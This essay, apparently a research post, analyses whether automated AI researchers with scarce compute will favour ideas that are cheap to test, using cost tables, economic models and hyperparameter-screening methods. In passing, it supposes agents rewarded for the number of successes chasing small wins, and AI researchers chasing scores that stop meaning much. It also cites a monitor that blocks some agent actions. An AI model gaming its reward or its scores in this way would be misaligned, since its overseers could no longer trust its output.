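# Do Compute-Limited AI Researchers Favour Ideas That Are Cheap to Test?

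## What automated AI researchers need compute for

Artificial intelligence research is an experimental science. Researchers can rarely work out on paper whether a new training method beats the old one, so they train models both ways and compare them. This takes compute, meaning processing time on specialised chips in data centres, and cognitive labour, meaning thinking, coding and analysis. For most of the field's history, people supplied nearly all of that labour. In 2026, AI systems supply a growing part of it at the leading companies. Some of these companies are openly working toward an automated researcher, an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and interprets the results with little human help.

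The number of automated AI researchers can grow faster than the supply of chips for testing their ideas. This mismatch has started an argument about which research gets done, as well as how fast. Researchers with plenty of labour and little compute might concentrate on questions that a small, quick experiment can settle, and neglect ideas that show their value only in a large, slow one. The usual replies are that starting with ideas that need little compute is efficient, and that human researchers already do this. To weigh these arguments, it helps to know how much compute research needs, what else the chips are used for, and how far automation has progressed.

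### From idea to training run

A typical project starts with an idea, such as a change to the rule for updating a model's weights during training. Researchers write the code and train a small model with the change, then a larger one if the result looks good. If the larger model also improves, the laboratory includes the change in the full training run for its next model. Projects rarely move straight through these stages, because a puzzling result at any stage sends researchers back to an earlier one.

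Some parts of AI research take much more labour than others. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers about how they spend their working days. They spent relatively little time on high-level planning, though the success of projects depended on it, and a lot on writing code, debugging and monitoring training runs. Large experiments add further work, because somebody has to spread the job across many chips and deal with the ones that fail. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides the work by role. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprises and decide which projects get compute. Research engineers write the code, keep the experiments running and look for efficiency gains.

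Almost all experiment compute, the computing power used to test research ideas, goes to running trials rather than to having ideas or coding them. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) per token (a fragment of text). The table below applies that rule to the first two rows and assumes a total for the last two. It also assumes a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Real prices and speeds vary, so only the proportions are very reliable.

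| Stage | Size | Chip-hours | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 100 million parameters, 2 billion tokens | 0.8 | under $2 | 50 minutes on 1 chip |
| Larger trial | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 8,300 | $17,000 | 33 hours on 256 chips |
| Near-frontier experiment | 10²⁵ operations | 6.9 million | $14 million | 29 days on 10,000 chips |
| Full training run | 10²⁶ operations | 69 million | $139 million | 29 days on 100,000 chips |

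A near-frontier experiment is one close in size to the largest training runs of its day. On these assumptions, it uses about eight million times as much compute as the small trial, but takes only about 800 times as long because ten thousand chips share the work. The time between starting to test an idea and learning whether it works is called feedback latency, and it comes on top of what the compute costs. Toner and colleagues use the term "serial experimentation" for the way experts in many fields learn, using each result to design the next test. A researcher running 50-minute trials can complete around 800 in sequence while a colleague waits for a single near-frontier result, and a thousand extra assistants would not shorten that wait.

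Anthropic published a real example of a low-compute project in April 2026. It gave nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model has to train a stronger one. The score is the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training recovers. Human researchers had reached 23% in seven days. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that the nine copies reached 97% in five days, using a combined 800 hours of research and $18,000 of compute, or about $22 an hour. One near-frontier experiment of the size in the table would cost more than 700 times as much.

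### Four claims on the same chips

A laboratory's chips have four main uses: running experiments, running the AI agents that do research, doing the final training of models meant for release, and serving customers. Time a chip spends on one use is unavailable for the other three.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish audited figures for how they use compute, with categories that include idle chips and the classifiers that screen for misuse. Their category of internal inference, which means running models for a company's own purposes, covers coding agents, evaluations, and the practice attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning (training by reward), so the line between running a model and training one is blurry. Their sample disclosure gives 64% of compute to research that makes models more capable and 19% to customers,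 but those numbers are invented for illustration. Outsiders have little better data, and Toner and colleagues describe the public evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on what companies choose to release.

Automation changes this budget because agents run on chips that could otherwise be used for experiments, whereas human researchers are paid a salary. In 2024, some of Owen's interviewees named the compute that agents would need, particularly agents running their own experiments, among the things that might hold automation back.

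### Why the labour can outgrow the experiments

If agents and experiments draw on the same chips, it may seem odd that one could race ahead of the other. A good part of the answer is that agents are cheap next to large experiments. By mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was getting through more than $600 of model use a day at the prices outside customers pay, as Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports. At that rate the $14 million experiment in the table would keep one such researcher in agents for over sixty years. Even the heaviest tenth of users, at $7,000 a day and up, would need more than five years to run through it. (OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers do, which makes the contrast sharper.)

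A person takes decades to become a good researcher, but a laboratory that has trained one capable model can start another copy as soon as it has free chips. When engineers find a way to run the model with less compute, the same chips can run more copies. Similar efficiency gains reduce the compute that small experiments need. They help less with near-frontier experiments, which have to grow as laboratories buy more chips and train larger models. The compute shortage is therefore likely to be worst for these larger experiments.

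The available figures loosely fit this picture. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or roughly a quarter every three months. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents did less work than people in June 2026. By early September, Pogorelec reports, they were logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, so agent labour had more than tripled relative to human labour in about three months. It would be a mistake to extrapolate far from these figures, because the first covers worldwide chip sales and the second a single company, the rise began from a low base as staff took up a new tool, and nobody has shown that an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's.

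OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August, and the company says the rise coincided with wider use of Codex, its coding agent, and with more available compute. A 50-minute trial and a month-long run each count as one experiment, so the figure does not show whether research is shifting toward smaller tests. OpenAI lists compute among the constraints that could matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

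### How far automation had got by late 2026

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026. It covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. The share of research and development that Claude leads made headlines, including *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

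"Leads" is AL4 on a scale that Anthropic took from Epoch AI, a research group that has broken AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through assistance, collaboration and leadership to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company rated its work. Staff drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or higher, but none was rated fully autonomous.

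The Claude model that grades the contribution of Claude models may share their blind spots. Anthropic calls the measurements a prototype and plans to admit independent evaluators. But a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to explain by a lenient grader alone, and other evidence also suggests a real increase. METR estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Agent activity is also extensive. Anthropic's analysis of its real-time monitor covered more than a billion agent decisions in August alone, of which the monitor blocked about 0.002%.

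Anthropic disclosed less about compute. Over one week in July, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety research. For research and development carried out by AI itself, the share was about 12%. Anthropic considers both figures conservative because they exclude work that improves safety and capability together, and it adds that safety research seldom needs compute on the scale of frontier training. The figures don't separate experiments from agents, or large experiments from small ones, so they can't show whether scarce compute is narrowing research.

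Leading a quarter of the work also falls short of choosing its direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims for a full automated researcher by March 2028, but says that for now people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Agents also don't reliably find new methods by themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time on experiments, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the human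 method's gain. This is an early result on a single technique, but it contrasts with the nine Claudes' success and suggests that success on one research problem with a clear score is a poor guide to success on the next.

In late 2026, people still make most of the decisions about which ideas deserve a large experiment, while agents do more and more of the lower-level work. The worry that researchers will favour ideas that need little compute to test is mainly about what happens as agents take over those decisions too.

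### Under the streetlight

Automated AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. When compute is limited, they may favour ideas that take little compute to test, even if other ideas are more promising.

Streetlight bias in AI research means favouring ideas that can be tested with small, quick experiments more than the saving in compute justifies. Some preference for such ideas is sensible. Suppose a small trial uses one unit of compute and has an expected gain of 2, while a large experiment uses 1,000 units. If the large experiment's expected gain is 1,500, a laboratory does better to run 1,000 small trials, provided it can find that many equally good ones. If the large experiment's expected gain is 3,000, choosing the small trials instead shows streetlight bias. It is also sensible to test a compute-intensive idea at small scale first, as long as the small result is a fair guide to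 the large one.

In both versions of the example, the laboratory's records show the same thousand small trials and no large experiment, so we cannot tell from them alone whether the researchers were biased. We would also need to estimate what the large experiment would have found, which nobody measured.

The harm from favouring ideas that take little compute to test depends on how soon the good ones run out. Economists of AI progress summarise this in a returns parameter, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Favouring these ideas may do little harm for years if good ones are plentiful, but if they are scarce, research could speed up at first and then stall while better ideas that need more compute remain untested. Does scarce compute steer automated researchers towards ideas that need little of it, and how much long-run progress would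 be lost as a result?

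## The case that scarce compute narrows what gets studied

The argument that scarce compute will narrow AI research has four steps. First, cheap labour makes large experiments relatively more expensive. Second, as the number of researchers grows, each has fewer chips. Third, something leads researchers to favour small tests more than the costs justify. Fourth, progress speeds up until the good ideas that can be tested at small scale run out, and then it slows.

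No single author seems to have made the whole argument, but several have made parts of it. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers, makes the point about costs. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on why AI that improves itself may lose momentum, covers much of the point about crowding. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* asks whether small trials miss the most important ideas. Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) comes closest to the whole argument. In its model, agents advance quickly at first and later fall behind, though they are limited by skill rather than compute.

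### Cheap labour and the relative cost of ideas

Suppose a cheap idea costs $10,000 in labour and $1,000 in compute to test, and an expensive one costs $50,000 in labour and $1 million in compute. The expensive idea costs about 95 times as much to test. If AI cuts labour costs a hundredfold, the total falls by 90% for the cheap idea but by only about 5% for the expensive one, which then costs about 910 times as much.

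| Cost of labour | Cheap idea | Expensive idea | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | $11,000 | $1,050,000 | 95 |
| 1/37.5 of today's | $1,270 | $1,001,000 | 790 |
| 1/100 of today's | $1,100 | $1,000,500 | 910 |
| Free | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The ratio rises because compute makes up 95% of the cost of the expensive idea but only 9% of the cost of the cheap one. It can't rise above 1,000, the ratio of the two compute bills.

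A budget of $10.5 million pays for ten expensive tests or about 950 cheap ones at today's prices. After the hundredfold cut, it still pays for ten expensive tests, but it could instead pay for more than 9,500 cheap ones. Choosing an expensive test then means giving up ten times as many cheap ones as before, so its expected benefit must be about ten times as large to justify the choice. This assumes that the laboratory can find thousands more cheaply testable ideas as good as the first few hundred.

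The second row of the table uses real prices. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that look for ways to correct known kinds of bad behaviour in AI models. It reports that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour to run and a human researcher $150, which is 37.5 times as much. If agents need five hours for what a person does in one, the ratio is about 430, still more than four times today's.

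Forethought's interviewees also expected automation to help small experiments more than large ones, because coding time makes up most of the cost of small ones. But they also described how agents could save compute by watching every run, catching subtle bugs and stopping failing experiments early. Some interviewees thought these savings would be small, and others thought they could be very significant. To bring the ratio in the example back to 95, agents would have to cut the expensive idea's compute cost nearly tenfold without reducing the cheap idea's.

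Faster preparation also makes large experiments take longer relative to small ones. Suppose a person needs a week to prepare a 50-minute trial and five weeks to prepare a 29-day training run. The large project takes about nine times as long as the small one. If agents prepare both a hundred times faster, the large project takes about 280 times as long, because the training run still lasts 29 days. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that even researchers running at superhuman speed would have to wait.

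### A hundred times the researchers on the same chips

If a laboratory divides 10,000 chips for experiments equally among 1,000 researchers, each researcher gets ten chips and can run the small trial described earlier (0.8 chip-hours) in five minutes and the larger trial (8,300 chip-hours) in about five weeks. If the number of researchers then grows a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a tenth of a chip. The small trial now takes eight hours, which is tolerable, but the larger trial takes nine and a half years.

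Equal shares are an extreme assumption, and no laboratory divides its chips this way. A near-frontier experiment would take one researcher with ten chips almost 80 years, so laboratories already pool their chips for such work. The same 10,000 chips would finish it in 29 days if pooled, however many researchers there are. Crowding therefore narrows research only if the people or systems that allocate compute fail to pool enough of it.

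AI systems might not get large amounts of compute. Interconnects expects human politics to keep affecting who gets compute, however good the models become, and doubts that companies will set aside billions of dollars' worth for AI systems to run experiments from start to finish. It describes the early gains from automation as local optimisations that use less than $1 million of resources a day. An agent with a small compute budget will study what it can test within that budget, even if it would have preferred to study something else.

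Variety may also grow more slowly than the number of agents. Interconnects argues that copies of similar models draw on the same range of solutions, so a laboratory with 10,000 of them can't usefully put them all on one problem. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* includes a similar limit in a growth model. It caps how well research inputs work in parallel, and runaway progress depends partly on how fast better technology raises that cap. If a hundred agents each use a hundredth of the chips to run much the same trial, the laboratory has used all its chips to get one result.

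In online debates about the speed of AI progress, sceptics also argue that ten times as many small experiments would bring far less than ten times the progress. A trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Other tricks don't work on small models. A model as weak as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would almost never solve a hard problem, so a training method that rewards correct solutions would rarely have anything to reward. Even a trick that works at scale has to fit with the rest of the training system, which takes senior researchers' time. The sceptics also ask why, if more small experiments are so valuable, rich laboratories haven't already hired large numbers of junior engineers to run them.

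The hiring argument is the weakest of these, since no laboratory could hire engineers at $4 an hour. The forum reply to doubts about whether small results carry over is that laboratories still use many methods first tested on models tiny by today's standards, so small experiments must teach something about large ones. The sceptics' case is also hard to reconcile with the fear of narrowing. If small experiments are worth so little, a laboratory that knows this will not be tempted by them, however little compute they need. For research to narrow in a harmful way, small tests have to seem more informative than they are, or someone has to gain from choosing them anyway.

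### When the preference becomes a bias

Streetlight bias requires a reason to rank ideas by something other than expected gain per dollar, so a change in relative prices is not enough to produce it. Four such reasons seem plausible, though the cases for two of them, credit and planning horizons, rest on reasoning about incentives rather than measurements of automated laboratories.

Rewarding researchers for frequent results could narrow what they study. Suppose one small trial in twenty succeeds. A thousand of them produce fifty successes, while a single large experiment using the same compute produces one at most. That one success might be worth two hundred of the small ones, but a researcher whose promotion depends on the number of successes, or an agent whose training reward does, would probably still choose the small trials. The result would be many improvements that add up to disappointingly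 little. Rewarding the size of the gain instead should shift the mix toward larger experiments, but that is hard to do promptly. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* points out that the evidence on which ideas are good is sparse and arrives long after someone proposes them.

A short planning horizon discourages slow experiments, even those that need few chips. If a laboratory must settle the design of its next model in four months, a six-month experiment will finish too late to help. The laboratory may commit 10,000 chips to a question for a day but refuse to commit one chip for a year. Extending the deadline should bring the slow projects back, even if the supply of compute stays the same.

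Automated research systems often have a built-in limit on how much they can test. *AIM* (2026), which presents a method for managing an agent's research ideas, defines the task as finding the best-performing idea within a set number of experiment runs, a set number of hours, or both. A limit on hours favours quick tests, but a limit on runs does not, and it favours large runs if they count the same as small ones. The choice of unit could therefore considerably affect what an agent decides to study.

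Even with the best incentives, laboratories could also misjudge ideas, because small trials can give misleading results. For Josephson, a key point of dispute about whether AI could rapidly improve its own software is whether the important algorithmic advances carry over from small models to large ones or need a lot of compute before their benefits appear. Forethought's interviewees reported that some new algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale.

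A laboratory that tests everything on small models first would reject a method that makes small models 5% worse but large models three times as efficient to train, and would keep a rival that saves 10% at every size. If research narrows because of this screening, patience and better rewards won't help, but the laboratory can check for mistakes by retesting a random sample of the rejected ideas at larger scale. If almost none do well, small trials are a reliable screen. Small trials can also pass ideas that later fail, which wastes large experiments but doesn't steer researchers away from good ideas.

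The last possible cause is that much of the benefit of a discovery goes to others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how discoveries leak from leading laboratories through gossip, job moves and reconstruction from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed with their own. Once rivals know something is possible, they can invest in copying it with much less risk.

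Suppose the expensive idea in the cost example, at $1.05 million, would be worth $3 million to the whole industry, and the laboratory that tests it keeps a third of that value. The laboratory would lose $50,000, so it would sensibly skip the test, even though the field as a whole would gain from it. Rivals also capture some of the value of cheap research, so this effect favours cheap ideas only if rivals capture a larger share of the value of expensive ones. That is plausible, since a rival who learns the outcome of a $14 million experiment saves much more than one who learns the outcome of a $2 trial. But rivals without enough chips can't copy a method that needs them. If this explanation is right, the bias should be weaker where a laboratory can keep its results secret, and stronger where several well-equipped rivals watch each other closely.

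### Narrowing that has little to do with chips

AI research agents already show signs of narrowness, though scarce compute may not be the cause. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas across scientific fields, using five agent frameworks and five language models. The ideas clustered more tightly than human papers in the same areas, and stayed much closer to the literature that the agents started from than later human work did. They also fell in areas of science that have historically had less impact. The study measured ideas before any compute was allocated to testing them, so agents might propose similar things even with unlimited compute.

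Agents also do best where a computer can check success automatically. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds that improvement loops work when they have an outside signal, and lists choosing what to work on among the judgements that nobody can yet verify this way. AI as Normal Technology, a publication on AI's effects, similarly contrasts tasks with a clear score, where agents have made progress, with open-ended research, where researchers have to backtrack and try unconventional approaches. Reed (2026) goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that isolated AI researchers would chase test scores that stop meaning much outside the laboratory, because they lack contact with real problems.

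A project that is easy to score may still need a lot of compute. A frontier training run needs a huge amount, yet it has a precise score, the error in the model's predictions. A small study of whether people find a model's advice useful needs little compute but is hard to score. If agents favour the training run over the study, the problem is the difficulty of scoring. Scarce compute is a more likely explanation if they favour tests that need little compute among projects that are equally easy to score.

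Anthropic expects automation to widen research, at least in AI safety. The company, which had nine copies of Claude work on weak-to-strong supervision, says that agents could take over well-specified problems, which now take up time its human researchers could spend on vaguer, riskier bets. This is a serious objection to the narrowing argument, especially for bets that mainly need thought. But researchers with more free time still can't run large experiments without chips, and the agents working on the smaller problems may be using those chips.

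### Faster at first, slower later

The claim about time is easiest to see in Cunningham and Shetty's model. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while agents pick faster but reach only a share λ, those on the lower branches. After spending H on people and A on agents, the share of apples left is

λe^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH)

where h and a are the rates at which people and agents find apples. Take λ = 0.6, h = 0.1 and a = 0.5, with spending in millions of dollars. After $2 million, agents alone have left 62% of the apples and people alone 82%. At $9 million they are level, at about 41%. At $20 million people have left only 14%, while the agents are stuck at 40%.

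The best plan in this example is to spend the first $3.6 million on agents, by which point half the apples are gone, and any further money on people. A laboratory has chosen badly if it keeps paying for the low apples when the same money would bring in more from the high ones. Because the easy apples go first, progress slows even under the best plan, so a burst of progress followed by a slowdown would not show that a laboratory had chosen badly.

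This becomes an argument about compute if the low apples are ideas whose value a small, quick experiment can settle, and the high apples are ideas that need a large or long one. The arithmetic stays the same, but what lets agents reach higher changes. In the original version, they reach higher when someone releases a better AI model. In the compute version, they reach higher when the laboratory gets more chips, makes large experiments more efficient, or finds small tests that predict large results better. Cunningham and Shetty suggest that agents will find it hard to improve pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, because feedback there is slow and expensive, but their model doesn't include the scarcity of compute for experiments.

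Some early results are consistent with this argument. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that tests hundreds of AI-generated ideas in parallel and uses the results to guide the search for better ones. On two problems in language-model training, the search found good ideas in few trials, but scaling it up helped only to a limited extent. Cunningham and Shetty also report that the researcher Andrej Karpathy used an agent to improve a small language model, with each trial limited to about five minutes on one chip. In two days the agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together reduced training time by about 11%.

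Scarce compute can't explain another of their examples, the shallower AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible. Everyone in the contest could test ideas with little compute. Two AI-assisted changes cut training time by about 1% each, while Muon, a human-designed method for updating the model's weights, cut it by 21%. Developers have since used Muon in models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, so it also shows that researchers can find an important idea with a small experiment.

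METR (2026) proposes measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents once labour, model use and experiment compute all count as costs. From the speedrun, METR estimates very roughly that a further 1% improvement costs $2,500 of human labour. Similar curves for large experiments would test the narrowing argument much more directly, but would cost far more to produce.

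For scarce compute to cause a slowdown that better choices would have avoided, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Labour keeps getting cheaper relative to large experiments. If agents became very good at saving compute on large runs, the cost ratio could stop rising or fall.
2. A large part of the gains still to come depends on ideas that small trials can't recognise.
3. Extra thinking can't replace the missing tests. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, observes that if good ideas are scattered at random, AI can't help researchers find them without testing, whereas if they follow a hidden pattern it could help a great deal. In the cost example, reasoning that raised the success rate of large experiments from one in twenty to one in two would make up for the whole rise in their relative cost.
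4. Good cheap ideas run short before the efficiency gains they bring make large experiments affordable. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sees a good chance that compute will not hold back a software-driven acceleration until its late stages.
5. Laboratories stay with small tests after the returns have fallen below what large ones would bring. A laboratory that rewards frequent results, or trusts small trials too much, might do so for a long time. One that regularly sets aside compute for a few large gambles would probably notice sooner.

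## The case that testing cheap ideas first is efficient

A laboratory that tests most of its ideas on small models may be using its chips well. Tom Davidson's work for Forethought gives much of the case for this view, though he was asking whether a shortage of compute would prevent a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. His arguments that a shortage might not prevent one also bear on whether preferring small tests does harm.

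### The strongest link

Economists often treat production as limited by its scarcest input. A bakery with a hundred bakers and one oven can sell no more bread than the oven can bake. If AI research works like this, scarce compute limits a laboratory's progress, however many automated researchers it has.

Davidson suggests thinking in terms of the strongest link instead. There are several routes to better AI, and only one has to work, so a shortage of compute would stop progress only if it blocked all of them. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, or design much more informative ones. They might improve scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or split a job into steps. They might also set up a loop in which models help produce the data for training better models. These routes depend on compute to different degrees, and researchers will take whichever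 depends on it least.

Some improvements that need little compute have already brought large gains. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, cites an analysis of improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as scaffolding and better prompts. A single improvement often helped as much in a particular area as a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. These gains multiply with those from better training methods, so a fivefold gain from scaffolding and a twofold gain in training would together give a tenfold gain.

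A sceptic would reply that the routes needing least compute may also have the fewest gains left. Suppose work on scaffolding doubles efficiency every month but runs out after three doublings, while work on pretraining doubles it every six months and has ten doublings left. Scaffolding is the faster route for three months and then yields nothing more. Starting with it does little harm if the laboratory prepares for the switch. But a pretraining experiment that takes months to plan and run should begin well before the scaffolding ideas run out, and a laboratory that always takes today's fastest route would begin it too late.

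Forethought accepts part of this. When it assumes a fixed stock of chips, it lowers its estimate of the returns parameter, r, from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2. The true figure would be near the bottom of that range if progress needs large experiments, and near the top if prompting and scaffolding can achieve a lot. If r is below 1, each doubling of research effort brings less than a doubling of efficiency, so self-improvement slows down. Davidson and the people who worry about narrowing therefore expect much the same shift toward research that needs little compute, but they disagree about how much progress that research can produce.

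### More experiments from the same chips

Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Forethought uses an Epoch AI estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a laboratory that bought no new chips could train eight times as many models of a given ability after two years.

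Davidson himself gives the sceptic's answer that perhaps only near-frontier experiments matter, such as those that use 1% of a laboratory's compute. A laboratory can run at most a hundred of these at a time, however good its algorithms are.

The first of his two responses is that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of the laboratory's compute. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. This is encouraging, but predicting how well a known method will do at a larger size is easier than predicting which of two methods will do better at that size. The gap between two good methods is often much smaller than the improvement that comes from size alone.

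Davidson's other response is that if the sceptic were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed, and he argues that it has not. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there is enough compute for far fewer near-frontier experiments than there was ten years ago. If the largest runs grew fourfold a year while the supply of compute doubled, for instance, the number of possible experiments would halve every year and fall about a thousandfold in a decade.

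This is a good argument against the claim that progress depends strictly on the number of large experiments. It is weaker as a guide to what happens when compute is scarce, for three reasons:

- The worldwide number may have fallen much more than the number at leading laboratories. A company that raises its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 million can still run 500 experiments a thousandth of the model's size, for half as much again.
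- The number of researchers grew over the same decade, which may have hidden some of the damage.
- Growing compute gave researchers new ground to search. As Forethought points out, each increase in scale let them try algorithms that work only at that scale, and they could pick the easy ones first. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have no new ground of this kind.

The last reason matters most for the fear of narrowing. It suggests that large runs may have supplied good ideas all along, even as their number fell. The supply of chips is still growing in late 2026, so large runs can still supply new ideas, but automated researchers may use up the easy ideas at each scale faster than new chips arrive.

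Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, meaning at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) within a year and without more chips. His estimate depends partly on how well extra thinking can replace compute.

### Sixty-four ideas, one full-size test

The habit of testing small first has a formal version. It comes from work on hyperparameters, the settings, such as the size of each learning step, that researchers choose before training starts. An algorithm known as successive halving gives every option a small test, drops the worst half, doubles the size of the test and repeats. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, describe a more general version in which the researcher chooses how many options to drop. With 64 ideas, a laboratory could keep the best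 quarter each time and quadruple the scale:

| Round | Ideas tested | Compute per idea | Cost of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 unit | 64 units |
| 2 | 16 | 4 units | 64 units |
| 3 | 4 | 16 units | 64 units |
| 4 | 1 | 64 units | 64 units |

The total is 256 units. Testing all 64 ideas at full size would cost 4,096 units, or 16 times as much.

The compute saved grows with the number of ideas. Suppose a laboratory has n ideas, a full-size test uses n units of compute, and narrowing the ideas to one takes k rounds of cuts. Successive halving then uses n(k + 1) units, while testing every idea at full size uses n². With 4,096 ideas and six rounds of cuts, successive halving uses 28,672 units and full-size testing uses almost 17 million, about 585 times as many. If automated researchers produce far more ideas than people do, laboratories gain far more from screening them on small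 models.

In this example, three quarters of the compute goes to tests above the smallest size, including a quarter that goes to a single full-size test. But 64 of the 85 tests are of the smallest size, so an outsider who only counted tests would see an obsession with small experiments. A laboratory with streetlight bias would instead stop after a round or two and start again with another 64 ideas.

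Screening need not take much longer either. If each test runs on one machine and there are 64 machines, the four rounds take 1, 4, 16 and 64 units of time, or 85 in total. That is about a third longer than the 64 units needed to run all the full-size tests at once.

### How a slow starter gets lost

This reasoning assumes that rankings at small scale roughly predict rankings at large scale. Imagine an idea that ranks 20th of the 64 at 1 unit, 4th at 4 units and 1st at every larger size. The first cut keeps only 16 ideas, so it eliminates this one, which would have passed every later cut. The laboratory spends one unit on the idea and then 192 more on its rivals, and nobody learns of the mistake because nobody tests the idea again.

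In *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015) consider models whose error settles toward a final value during training. They show that an early ranking of two models is sure to be right once each model's error is within half the final gap between them. If the final errors are 2.0 and 2.2, each early error must be within 0.1 of its final value. Models with similar final errors therefore need longer tests than models that are clearly worse. Researchers usually don't know how fast the errors will settle, and without knowing this they can never rule out that a model they dropped was the best.

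One way to protect slow starters is to test some ideas at larger sizes from the start. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) runs several versions of successive halving, from one that begins with many tiny tests to one that runs every test at full size. In the example, this method would start 64 ideas at 1 unit, 22 at 4 units, 8 at 16 and 4 at 64, and would use 1,000 units in all. If the laboratory drew each of the three smaller groups at random from the same 64 ideas, the slow starter would have about a 46% chance of a first test above the smallest size, which is low for that much compute. In the *Hyperband* experiments, the version that begins with tiny tests beat the full mixture on two of three image-recognition tasks when run on its own, so slow starters can't have mattered much there. But those experiments were about choosing settings for small networks, and new training methods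 may behave differently.

A more recent experiment is closer to AI research. In *Discovered, Not Designed*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an AI system propose changes to a 185-million-parameter language model. In the staged version, the system tried its changes on 2% or 5% of the training data, moved promising ones to about 10%, and ran only those that passed both stages on all of it. In the direct version, it tried every change on the full data. Both versions had the same total compute.

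| | Full-size tests | Gains of at least 1% | Best gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tests first | 39 | 13 | 2.48% |
| Full-size tests only | 70 | 0 | 0.92% |

The staged version could revise its ideas far more often, with 100 rounds of proposals in each search compared with 14. Small tests help researchers improve ideas as well as choose among them, a benefit that the arithmetic of successive halving leaves out. The staged searches also shared results with one another, which may explain part of their success. The full-size model was tiny by the standards of a leading laboratory, so the result provides little evidence about ideas that need billions of parameters.

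The same study suggests that early cuts should be lenient. In a separate task, predicting how long people watch a video, one design did worse than the starting model on one of the small datasets but reduced the error by 2.17% on a larger one. Peng and colleagues kept it because they required gains on only two of four other datasets, and they would have rejected it if they had required gains on all four.

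### Ladders of scale

AI companies screen ideas on a "ladder" of models of increasing size. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on Inclusion AI's Ling 2.0 models, describes a "wind tunnel" of five models with between 500 million and 8 billion parameters. The team extrapolates from these to runs with 100 times as much compute. Checking an idea this way takes about 1% of the compute of a full training run. Together, the five runs use 35% as much compute as the team's previous test, a single longer run on one mid-sized model.

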